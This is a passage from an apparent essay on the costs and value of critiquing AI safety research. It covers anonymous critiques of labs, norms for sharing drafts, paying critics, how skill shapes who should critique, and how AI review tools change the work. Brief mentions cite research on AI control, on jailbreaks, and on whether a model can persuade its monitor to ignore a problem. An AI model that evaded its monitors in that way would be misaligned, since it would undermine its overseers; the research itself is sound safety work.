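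Omega's account of Redwood's funding helps explain the anonymity, because anyone who criticised Redwood under their own name was also, in effect, criticising a decision by the field's largest donor. About $20 million of the $21 million that Omega had identified came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. One of the foundation's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and many of the foundation's staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. About ten people told Omega they felt pressure to conform or defer to others in that office.

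The post took Omega at least 50 hours, which is $5,000 of work at $100 an hour. Redwood was spending about $6.6 million a year on its own operations, so an improvement of less than 0.1% in how it used one year's money would cover that cost. If Redwood's staff spent another 100 hours responding, the threshold would rise to about 0.2%. Nobody has shown that the critique improved anything, but the possible gain to the field was large compared with the cost, while the writers could expect no credit.

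Redwood saw a draft, supplied corrections, and privately told Omega that it disagreed with the claim that Redwood's leaders did not prioritize work culture. Even so, Omega had to edit the post several times on 31 March. It removed one complaint because the incident had happened somewhere else. A signed post could have contained the same mistake, but readers could have used the writers' track records to help decide how far to trust the rest.

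Some commenters on the post asked for something more useful than a list of faults. A reader quoted in *Linkpost Critiques of Redwood Research* suggested three steps Redwood could take and asked Omega to propose interventions in future reports. Omega agreed to consider this if it had time.

The second post, also called *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, was harsher. It was about Conjecture, a London company that had raised about $10 million from investors. Omega rated Conjecture's public research as below the standard of a workshop paper, questioned the chief executive's trustworthiness, and advised against further funding until the company dealt with these concerns. Some accusations came from people Omega couldn't name, which Omega admitted made it hard for Conjecture to answer. Omega printed the company's response with the post.

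Readers could check Omega's criticisms of particular papers without knowing who wrote them, because the papers were public, but not what an unnamed source said about a private conversation. An anonymous writer also has no reputation to back up such a source. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply to the series, accepts anonymity for whistleblowing and very sensitive subjects, but defends a general right to face one's accuser. It argues that abuse is an obvious risk when unnamed people can urge an organisation to stop hiring and raising money until it has answered them.

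Omega had warned readers not to assume that its members had nothing to gain. It could have reduced suspicion by saying whether any of them worked for a competitor or had left Redwood on bad terms. But in a small field, even this can identify someone. Omega counted only around ten people who had left Redwood, so calling a member a former employee would have narrowed the search to that group.

Being anonymous also didn't stop the writers from feeling hurt. *Omega's Shortform* describes several tough days after the Conjecture post, which had taken many weekends to write. Answering comments took several more hours. The main non-technical writer thought people would have phrased their comments differently if they had known whom they were addressing. But one commenter who disagreed strongly with both critiques offered to help with the next one, because they wanted more people to examine organisations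 in the field.

### Leaving criticism out

Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* gives three reasons for keeping strong criticism out of the newsletter. When he disliked a paper, he expected that talking to its authors would improve his view of it about 90% of the time. He also saw a risk of an information cascade and did not want to alienate people.

The 90% figure is a guess, and a more favorable opinion isn't necessarily more accurate. Authors know things they left out of the paper, but they are also motivated to defend it, and it's hard to stay critical of someone who has just been patient and friendly. Shah's opinion of a paper might also have improved only from very bad to fairly bad, and readers would still have wanted to know that the paper was fairly bad.

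Shah recognised that leaving things out could mislead readers, who couldn't tell from a neutral summary whether he thought the paper was adequate or poor. He put strong critiques in a separate version for colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a script removed them from the public one. The people who could most easily have asked him in person therefore had the best access to his negative opinions.

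He also accepted that disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress, but thought it didn't need to happen in a newsletter. He expressed stronger disagreements on the Alignment Forum, by email and in conversation. This seems reasonable for a digest that hundreds of people read quickly. One reader called the policy sensible but said it made them less likely to feel an urgent need to correct something. The policy may therefore have contributed to the shortage of comments that made the newsletter so hard to evaluate.

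### Showing a draft first

If talking to the authors usually changes a critic's mind, the critic should talk to them before publishing. In *Run Posts By Orgs*, Kaufman (2023) argues that people in effective altruism should normally show a critical post to the organisation concerned about a week in advance. The critic needn't change anything and can refuse repeated requests for delay.

He is mainly concerned about organisations that get no warning of a critique. Their staff can drop other work and answer over the weekend, or they can answer later, when many readers have already lowered their opinion of the organisation and won't see the reply. He cites as a good example a critique of the Happier Lives Institute's estimate of how therapy benefits a patient's household. The critic sent the institute a draft in advance, and the institute published a detailed response alongside the critique.

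In the discussion of *Run Posts By Orgs*, Kaufman gave a second example, a forum post questioning a $1.6 million grant by the charity Founders Pledge. He thought the post read like the exposure of a corrupt deal, although that was probably not the intention, and that a slow reply would have left many people with the wrong impression. Another participant read it as a dull record of a search that had found little. If readers differ this much, a critic can't easily predict how much damage a post will do, which is a reason to give organizations advance notice even when the criticism seems mild.

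Giving notice also burdens critics, and Kaufman admits that his norm will lose some good posts because some people write only if they can publish straight away. He wrote his own post in one sitting and wasn't sure he would always manage to write one if he had to wait a week to publish it. The work grows with the number of organisations criticised. Elizabeth, a forum user who tested the norm with a critique of many organisations, emailed 12 addresses, sent one Facebook message and made one open call for information. At half an hour each, 14 contacts would take seven hours, not counting time spent on replies.

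Some critics are afraid to contact the organisation they are criticising. A participant from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, objected to *Run Posts By Orgs* that people who feel harmed by an organisation may stay silent if they have to contact it first. He compared this to finishing a problem set at university but being unable to face handing it in to professors who he felt disliked him. He guessed that, for two critical posts about other organisations, having to talk to the organisation first would have raised the chance that the post was never published, or was published a year late, by about 40%.

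If a rule of this kind stops 40% of critiques, the rest must be 67% more valuable on average to make up for the loss, compared with about 5% if it stops 5%. Notice could easily improve a technical critique by 5%, but is much less likely to improve an account of mistreatment by 67%. Kaufman added an exception for critics who fear retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation, which answers much of this objection. But using the exception reveals that a critic is afraid, and some critics are afraid to reveal that.

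The Lightcone participant said that nobody needed to check with his organisation before criticising it, because he wanted outsiders to be able to assume they would have heard any bad news about it. Similarly, if critics are free to publish about a research group without permission or delay, an absence of criticism is better evidence that the group's work is sound.

Another participant asked whether people should also show positive posts to an organisation's biggest critics. Kaufman liked the idea but didn't know how a writer would find those critics or whether they would keep a draft private. Without a step like this, the norm of giving notice makes criticism slower to publish than praise. Kaufman didn't want readers to downvote posts published without notice, and preferred that critics mention when they had shared a draft and that organisations thank them for it. *Productive criticism*,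 a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a week or two of notice and warns that long delays can turn into silent vetoes. A critic can prevent this by naming the publication date in the first email.

### Paying critics

Money can compensate critics for lost credit, but the amounts are often small. The AI Futures Project paid each of its critics $500, which covers about eight hours of work at $60 an hour, while Omega's first post took 50 hours or more. A payment of this size mainly shows publicly that the forecasters welcomed the criticism. That may be worth more to a critic than the money, because it reduces the fear of causing offence.

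A bounty paid only for errors has to be much larger than the cost of one check, because it must also cover the checks that find nothing. In the earlier invented example, a critic spends four weeks checking a claim and has a 15% chance of finding and showing an error. Four weeks at $60 an hour cost $9,600, so the bounty would have to be $64,000 for the critic to break even on average. A funder could instead pay $9,600 for each check, whatever it finds. The average cost is the same, but the critic no longer bears the risk of going unpaid and is less tempted to present a doubtful point as an error.

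Bounties also work best when both sides can agree on what counts as an error. They can usually agree that a program has a bug, but not on whether a trend line has the right shape, as in the dispute over AI 2027. A bounty could therefore draw critics towards small, verifiable mistakes and away from doubtful assumptions that matter more.

Contests can reward broader arguments because judges decide what is valuable. Effective altruists held a criticism contest in 2022. The pay can be very low. If 250 people each spend 50 hours entering a contest with $50,000 in prizes, they earn an average of $4 an hour. A contest may still be worthwhile for people who already had a critique in mind and needed a deadline. But if the people under criticism choose the judges, entrants have a reason to write what the judges can comfortably accept.

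LessWrong's annual review instead has users reassess posts from an earlier year. By then people have had time to find out which ideas were useful, and the review gives them a reason to say so in public. The delay makes the review less useful for redirecting work. In the example of 20 researcher-years spread over two years, a critique that arrives a year late can influence only half of that work, and the uptake it needs to break even doubles from 5.6% to 11.1%. The review is better suited to ideas that people will use for many years.

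### Whether forums reward criticism too much

Ben West worried on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who do things get too much criticism compared with positive feedback, and he proposed awards to counteract this.

There are good reasons to take the worry seriously. Disagreement attracts attention, and Shah thought his newsletter probably had fewer readers because he avoided it. A critic who spends an hour on a pointed post may also cause five employees to spend two hours each on a reply, which they have to write even if the post is mistaken. If people learn that every visible project attracts such posts, some will choose less visible projects or publish less.

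Criticism can also discourage risky research, because a group that pursues long shots will look unproductive until one succeeds. Omega approved of such research in principle and said that rigorous negative results are useful, yet it judged Conjecture harshly on about a year of early output. Omega complained partly that the work lacked rigour, which is a fair criticism at any stage. But a young organisation that expects this kind of scrutiny may prefer small projects that reliably produce a paper.

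West was raising a concern about effective altruism in general, and he gave no figures. Attention on a forum is also different from professional credit. A popular post may get a hundred votes and a week of lively comments without helping its writer get a research job, and Omega's members couldn't list their votes on a CV.

The forums may well reward opinions about an organisation's strategy too much and checks of technical claims too little. An opinion about strategy is quick to write and anyone can join the discussion, while checking the numbers behind a technical claim takes much longer and gives readers less to argue about. Toby Ord's argument about reinforcement learning, for example, was much discussed but not audited. A check that finds no error is even less likely to attract comments, although Kaufman counts a simple "this checked out" as a good outcome. Awards of the kind West proposed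 could go to people who publish such confirmations, which would also give the original researchers some of the positive feedback he thought they lacked.

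## How skill and career stage change the choice

A critique that takes one researcher three months may take another six. The slower researcher can still be the right person to write it if they would give up less technical work in six months than the faster one would in three. Economists call this a comparative advantage, and a person can have one even if someone else is faster at everything.

Suppose two hypothetical researchers, A and B, differ in experience. In a year, A can produce one technical result or four critiques. B, who is new to the field, can produce 0.2 results (one every five years) or two critiques. A is better at both, but gives up a quarter of a result for each critique, while B gives up only a tenth.

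If the field needs two critiques this year and A writes them, A has half a year left for research, and together A and B produce 0.7 results. If B writes them, A finishes a whole result, so the field gets the same two critiques and 0.3 more results.

This division of work is best only if a critique is worth between a tenth and a quarter of a result. Below a tenth, both should do technical work, and above a quarter, both should write critiques.

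### When the beginner is the wrong critic

B gives up 40% as many results per critique as A does, so B loses the advantage if B's critiques achieve less than 40% as much as A's. This could happen because some flaws take A's skill to find. If B finds one in three of the flaws that A would find, B gives up 0.3 of a result for each one, which is more than A gives up. It could also happen because readers ignore B. The two losses multiply, so a beginner who finds 60% of the flaws that A would find and persuades 60% as many readers achieves 36% as much as A.

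B's critiques may also take up A's time, since A may have to check the drafts, or answer them if they target A's own papers. In a 48-week year, A can spend up to 7.2 weeks on each of B's critiques before A would have done better to write it alone. But many beginners may depend on A. If twelve of them write two critiques each and every critique takes A a week, A loses half a year of research, which is worthwhile only if the field wanted all 24 critiques.

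Two researchers can give up less research output by sharing the work of a critique than either would by doing it alone. If researcher A spends a week finding the doubtful step and researcher B spends 12 weeks testing it, they give up about 0.07 of a result to produce the critique.

### Advice to beginners

Beginners have good reasons to start with critiques, replications or summaries, since they give up little technical work to write them. Repeating an experiment teaches a method, and beginners can check their results against the published ones. A public write-up also gives strangers some evidence of ability. Reading a proof or rerunning an analysis needs little equipment. But early work may be too weak to help anyone, and time spent on other people's research can delay learning the skills needed to produce new results.

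In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) recommends starting experiments almost immediately. He allows at most a month for the basics, including programming a small language model from scratch. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, with at least an hour after each one to work out what went wrong. Longer projects, in sprints of a week or two, should start only after that. He warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code, a common mistake among academic types.

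He reasons that people learn fastest where feedback is quickest. A learner can often see within minutes whether an experiment worked. Research taste, the ability to recognise promising ideas, takes much longer to develop, so he suggests getting a first problem from a mentor or slightly extending someone else's paper. He also leaves practice at explaining results until later, which is a reason to doubt distillation as a way into the field.

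By this reasoning, replication is a good early exercise because the original paper supplies the problem, while a critique of a whole research programme is a bad one because it depends on taste. Nanda also finds that novices often become confident in a research direction before they learn to doubt their bad ideas. He thinks they can learn from pursuing such an idea and discovering that it was wrong, and little is lost if the project is private and lasts three days. In a published critique, the same overconfidence makes harmful false refutations more likely.

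Limited computing power need not push beginners toward critique, at least in interpretability. Nanda says the field needs little of it, and he sets exercises on GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model. *AGI safety career advice* similarly says people can start deep learning research with first-year undergraduate mathematics, though they need to be able to code. Beginners who want to study the largest models have a stronger reason to choose critique, since they can read papers about experiments they could not afford to run.

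How much B should practise technical work depends on how quickly B improves. If a critique is worth 0.15 of a result, a year of critiques is worth 0.3 and a year of technical work only 0.2. But suppose a year of technical practice would double B's later technical output to 0.4 results a year, while a year of critiques would leave it unchanged. Compared with writing critiques throughout, B would then produce 0.1 less in the first year and 0.1 more in every later year, and would be ahead from the third year. If writing critiques improved B's technical work just as much, B should start with critiques. There seems to be no good measurement of how much skill carries over from critiques to technical work, though it is probably more for critiques that involve running experiments than for those that involve only reading.

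Visible work may also do less for a career than beginners hope. For MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They relied mainly on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted, which they found more informative than publications. MATS runs a fellowship that gives people this kind of experience, so it stands to benefit from the finding. It describes the report as a synthesis of impressions.

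If the finding is right, critics may gain less from posting a critique for strangers than from sending it to the paper's author with code that reproduces the problem. An impressed author can recommend the critic to employers. A short private message about a bug could still offend the author, but it is less likely to do so than a public post.

### What companies can use

Rohin Shah leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities.) In an interview that Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Shah gave advice to outside researchers who want a company to use their work soon. His advice is particularly useful to beginners, who are less likely to know what companies need.

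He suggested asking someone at the company before starting, which surprisingly few people do. He also wanted outsiders to bring either a solution or a way of measuring a problem. He said research that only improves understanding is good, but a company probably won't use it unless it concerns a core problem. A proposed solution should be as simple as possible, and its designer should check how much computing power and delay it adds. Datasets, tests and monitoring systems are fairly easy for a company to adopt.

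Shah's example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, shows how a critic can be right about a fact and wrong about what it means. For a while, researchers kept finding jailbreaks and concluding that companies were bad at aligning their models or that no defence was possible. Google DeepMind had not even tried to stop jailbreaks, Shah said, because it didn't think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry. It now wants research on defences. An outsider could not easily have known this from the experiments, but someone inside could have explained it in a few sentences. (Shah was describing his own employer's reasons, and he didn't claim to know those of other companies.)

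He also complained about poorly tuned baselines, the standard methods that a new method has to beat. Researchers often set up a baseline once and don't adjust it properly, usually without meaning to, which makes the new method look better than it is.

This suggests a good project for a beginner, though Shah didn't propose it. The beginner could take a paper with public code, tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and see whether the new method still does better. The work requires more patience than taste, and it teaches experimental skills. The result is a number that other people can check without trusting the beginner's judgement, so they are less likely to ignore it. The beginner may get little credit, but a company choosing between the two methods could use the result.

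When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named Redwood Research's work on AI control, especially its distinction between trusted and untrusted models and its method for comparing the safety and usefulness of different precautions. He also valued a group of papers on monitoring a model's written reasoning, although he couldn't name one that was a big deal by itself. Some of them tested whether a model could persuade its monitor to ignore a problem. A beginner is much more likely to contribute one careful test to a body of work like this than to invent the next framework for control.

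### The price of a senior hour

Experienced researchers can often tell quickly which step of an argument is doubtful, and other people pay attention when they say so. Both are reasons for them to write critiques. But they could also spend that time on their own research or on training someone else, and training is easy to overlook.

In its interviews, MATS Research identified a shortage of people who can supervise as a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so even organisations with money to hire turn down promising people who would need training and look for those who can work almost alone.

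In the invented example, four weeks of mentoring reduces A's research output by about 0.08 of a result. If the mentoring makes everything B produces 50% better, B's annual output rises from 0.3 to 0.45, which makes up for A's loss in under seven months. In the same four weeks, A could write only a third of a critique, worth 0.05. A senior researcher who is good at mentoring should therefore compare a critique with mentoring as well as with research, unless nobody else could write the critique. The doubts that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published about its own earlier aims were a critique of this kind, because outsiders knew less about what the work had achieved.

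Even very short tasks add up. If A's time is worth five times B's, 15 minutes spent answering an email is worth 75 minutes of B's time. The reply is worthwhile if it has about a one in 400 chance of saving B from a pointless three-month project. Almost any sensible question meets that threshold, but answering twenty a day would take five hours. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he gets too many emails, so people who write to him probably won't get much of a reply, but he thought most of the people who report to him would be fairly excited to talk. This is comparative advantage again, since they can answer most of the same questions and their time is worth less.

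A senior researcher can also save time by writing one assessment that many people can use. Employers told MATS that ordinary academic references were nearly useless because every professor calls their students brilliant. MATS suggests that mentors instead complete a structured evaluation of each fellow's qualities, such as taste and independence. An hour spent on an evaluation could inform several hiring decisions, though mentors may hesitate to criticise fellows they like.

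### One researcher's yearly accounts

Few people publish how they divide their time. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, has published reviews of his research for 2022, 2024 and 2025. He is funded by the Astera Institute and writes mainly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Byrnes gave percentages for his time only in his review of 2022. Until May, he spent nearly all his working time on a 15-post introduction to his ideas, which grew out of the background section of a technical post. He guessed that he spent "something like" 45% of his time in the second half of the year on his main project, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach. The main project was to work out how human social instincts operate in the brain.

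Explaining therefore took about two fifths of the whole year but only about a tenth of the later months, so a record of a typical autumn week would have missed most of it. Byrnes did not count time spent responding to other people separately. He included emails and forum comments in other research, so they could have taken at most somewhat less than 45% of his time in the later months.

Byrnes skipped the review of 2023, and the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* lists posts by subject without giving hours. At least two of the posts respond to named people. Byrnes (2025), in *My AGI safety research*, divides the next year into eight lines of work, again without giving each one's share of his time, but mentions how long a few tasks took. A reply to a blogger's series on psychology took a day or two, less than 1% of a working year. He spent a week on heritability after reading a book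 about it over the holidays, and says the week has "borne a lot of fruit" since, though the subject seems far from AI safety.

Byrnes uses comparative advantage to explain part of how he divides his time. In 2022 he wrote that outreach was stressful and not particularly his comparative advantage, except with neuroscientists, whom he was unusually well placed to reach. But he chose to work on the alignment problem even though he found it harder than neuroscience, because he thought the results would be worth more. He described his neuroscience research in 2024 as zipping down a street and his attempt to solve the alignment problem in 2025 as wading through waist-deep mud. The example of A and B leaves out this difference in value because it covers only how many results a person can produce.

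Byrnes's reviews also describe criticism he gave and criticism he received. In 2025 he had long arguments on Twitter with Matt Clancy and Konrad Kording about the economics of superintelligence, and as far as he could tell he changed neither of their minds. A coworker, Seth Herd, found a critical mistake in an early draft of two of his posts, so he rethought and rewrote them completely. Sceptical questions from a commenter, Sharmake Farah, led to two more posts. These cases suggest that criticism has the most effect when the author is still working on the idea and wants to hear it, though Byrnes could notice changes in his own mind more easily than changes in the minds of his opponents' readers.

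Byrnes's record can show that his allocation is possible and how the categories overlap, but nobody knows what he would have produced with a different split, so it can't tell us whether he chose well. His circumstances are also unusual. He has had the same funder since August 2022, and he believes that most of the field is preparing for the wrong kind of AI. A doctoral student who needs publications, or a manager with ten staff, could not simply spend 45% of their time on a single long project as he did.

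Readers' votes don't settle whether Byrnes chose well. At the end of 2025, he planned to work out what would happen if an AI had something like human social instincts. His notes on that subject, a 42-minute read, were the longest of the 19 posts he published on LessWrong between January and August 2026, and they had 74 points. A six-minute post about the training of language models had 382. Short posts on popular subjects have more potential voters, and votes, like citations, can't show whether anyone will use the work.

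## How AI tools change the price of each kind of work

An AI tool that makes experiments easier to run can shift a researcher's time toward technical work or toward critique. In the earlier example with square-root curves, doubling the value of each week of technical work cuts the best amount of critique from 10.6 weeks to 3.3. But that example treats the two activities as separate. If someone has to check each result before anyone can rely on it, more results require more checking, and people have to do the parts of it that the tools do badly.

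Suppose a result takes $p$ hours of human time to produce and $k$ hours to check, and is useful only after both. The share of time that should go to checking is

$$\frac{k}{p+k}.$$

The table applies this to one researcher with 1,920 working hours a year, using invented numbers.

| Tools available | Hours to produce | Hours to check | Checked results a year | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
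| None | 100 | 20 | 16 | 17% |
| For production only | 20 | 20 | 48 | 50% |
| For checking only | 100 | 4 | 18 | 4% |
| For both | 20 | 4 | 80 | 17% |

Human time moves towards checking only if the tools cut the cost of producing results faster than the cost of judging them.

### What agents can produce

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, do best when a score shows whether they have succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score on three to five benchmarks. For all ten problems,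 the model trained with the leading method also did better than the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these problems each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems the researchers covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours. Neither figure includes the computing time for training or the work of choosing and validating the benchmarks.

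The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

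They also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems like these, an experienced researcher's suggestion may add little, but a good benchmark helps a lot because without one the agents have nothing to improve. Building a benchmark is technical work, so making experiments easier to run doesn't necessarily push people into critique.

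Agents do much worse on open questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then refereed the agents' papers.

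The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, and dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

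Two questions are a tiny sample, and the referees knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Still, when the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the failures recurred. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

If agents can do the engineering but can't tell when an idea deserves a better test, replication may be the first kind of checking to take researchers much less time, because it is mostly engineering. A critic could have an agent rerun a doubtful experiment and spend the time saved on choosing which results to doubt. This is less welcome for beginners, because agents would be doing work that beginners can already do well, such as rerunning experiments and tuning baselines.

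### Finding errors

Software can now cheaply find many of the simpler mistakes in published papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty proofs and numbers that differ between the text and a table. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and cost less than $0.50 per paper.

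The team examined 316 of these flags in 60 papers by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To estimate how much the checker missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive. In one paper, a single faulty step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. All 60 papers came from those in which the checker had flagged at least one substantive mistake, so its precision may differ in other papers.

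Deciding which flags are correct now costs far more than producing them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in the natural and health sciences, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that speed, checking the five or so flags on each of the 60 papers would take about 50 minutes per paper. At $60 an hour, that costs $50 per paper, a hundred times as much as running the checker.

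This still takes much less time than the four-week critique in the earlier example, which broke even at an uptake of 5.6%. If a day spent following up a flag could replace those four weeks, with the other numbers unchanged, the break-even uptake would fall to about 0.3%. But the checker doesn't increase uptake, because someone still has to get each correction to the people who rely on the paper.

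Bianchi and colleagues told the checker to ignore experimental design and novelty, so it misses many of the most important criticisms. A tool like this might have found the bug in the AI 2027 timelines model, but it would not have checked whether the growth curve had the right shape.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists rated broader criticisms that human referees and three AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether a criticism was correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human referee of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human referee had made. Part of the AI reviewers' advantage may come from their instructions, which limited them to five criticisms per paper. The human reviews averaged almost nine, and a referee who had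 to choose five would probably leave out the weakest.

The AI reviewers also repeated one another more often, with pairs overlapping on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. A second AI reviewer is cheap, but this overlap reduces how much it adds.

### AI reviews at conferences and in a journal

The AAAI-26 conference gave each of its 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, at less than $1 per paper. In the survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful. But 49.4% thought the AI review had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance.

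At ICLR 2026, many reviewers apparently used AI to write whole reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) bases its estimate on software from Emi's own company, which sells AI-text detectors. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes another detector, which classified only 5% of reviews as fully AI-generated in a sample of about 600 papers, compared with 24% for Pangram's software. Nobody knows the true figure, but ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews in total, so 5% would be roughly 4,000 reviews and 21% roughly 16,000.

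According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), fully AI-generated reviews gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human-written reviews. Emi suspects this is because chatbots tend to flatter. Another explanation may be that reviewers who leave the work to a chatbot would have been lenient anyway. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI referee was much harsher and never recommended acceptance. Both papers were poor, though, so this can't show whether the referee recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

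Checking reviews for AI use also takes human time. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose their use of AI. Because detectors can be wrong, it uses them only to choose which reviews its senior reviewers should examine. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers connected with 398 reviewers who had broken AI-use rules they had agreed to follow.

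The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, argues that checking whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. This is a strong objection to trusting an AI's overall verdict, but a weaker one to using it to find particular errors. A referee can often confirm in minutes that a proof divides by zero, even if finding the mistake would have taken hours.

The Alignment Journal plans to use AI mainly for errors of this second kind. Its founders want software to check papers before review for problems that an editor can confirm from a paragraph or two. They are also considering reports from specialised services such as Refine, at about $30 each, although Kirgis and colleagues valued their one Refine credit at $60. Even at $60, a report would cost only 2% of the roughly $3,000 per paper that the journal expects to pay its reviewers. If three people each spend half an hour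 reading the report and their time is worth $100 an hour, the reading costs $150, which is more than the report itself.

Reviewers would see the AI report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't steer their first opinion. The founders are unsure whether the specialised services do better than a good prompt to an ordinary chatbot, and they know of no systematic, independent comparison. They also describe an experiment at ICLR 2025 in which software privately suggested improvements to reviewers' drafts. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and human judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Used this way, AI makes an hour of human reviewing more valuable.

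### When review falls behind

At software companies, AI has already reduced the work of producing code more than the work of reviewing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The paper measures output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

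Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also wrote less. The share of changes with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

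The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. They also regard their estimates as an upper bound, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

Flat error rates would be less reassuring in research than in software. Faulty code often breaks something that a user notices, but a wrong claim about how future AI systems will behave could go unnoticed for years. When a company is short of reviewers, unreviewed changes can pile up in a queue. Safety researchers can post preprints without review, so a shortage would mostly leave more unchecked papers online.

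The extra output also differs in quality. The company's engineers accepted most of what the AI tools wrote, while the agents' open-ended papers were not worth publishing. Bad papers still take time to reject, so if AI tools add 300 of them to a field and someone spends 20 minutes on each, the field loses 100 hours. The software evidence is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the change in research, but a poor guide to its size.

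### Surveys and reading lists

AI tools could make surveys worthwhile for much smaller audiences. In the earlier example, a survey that took 60 hours to write and saved 100 readers half an hour each lost 10 hours overall. If AI tools reduce the writing and checking to 10 hours, the same survey gains 40 hours, and it would break even with only 20 readers. But readers have these tools too. If a chatbot's summary already saves each reader 25 of those 30 minutes, the survey saves 100 readers only about 8 more hours in total, so it is again not worth the 10 hours of work.

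A published survey has to offer something that a chatbot's summary lacks, such as reliable coverage. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a test in which people selected the papers and a model wrote the review. The review looked competent at first, but the model had left out eleven of the papers. The researchers could notice this because they had selected the papers themselves. Someone who also asks a chatbot to find the papers has no list to check the review against.

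The papers written by Kirgis and colleagues' agents also cited far fewer works than the human papers on the same questions, 36 compared with 69 in one case and 16 compared with 52 in the other. This doesn't prove that the agents' literature reviews were worse, and they impressed the original authors.

Invented references are easier to catch than missing ones. Anyone can look up a suspicious reference in a minute, but nothing in the text shows that a relevant paper was left out. An automated audit of 100 of the AAAI reviews flagged 2 of 1,356 references as possibly invented, and both were real, according to the Alignment Journal. But ICLR has rejected papers for invented references, so the risk probably depends on how carefully people use the tools.

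Other agents may become the main readers of AI-written surveys. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, four agents wrote a survey of existing methods before the others began. When the team removed this step for one problem, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%. The team ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

Of the methods the agents tried against sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach, which dominates the published literature. Shah worried that his newsletter might similarly lead human readers to agree too readily. The lack of variety did no obvious harm in this experiment, perhaps because the benchmarks quickly showed which methods worked. A researcher who used an AI-written reading list to choose a research programme would not learn so quickly whether the choice was a good one. The AAAI complaints about novelty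 and significance also suggest that AI tools are weakest at the judgement a reading list most depends on. For now, someone who knows a subject well may add more by choosing and ordering the papers than by summarising them.

### Whether human critique gains or loses value

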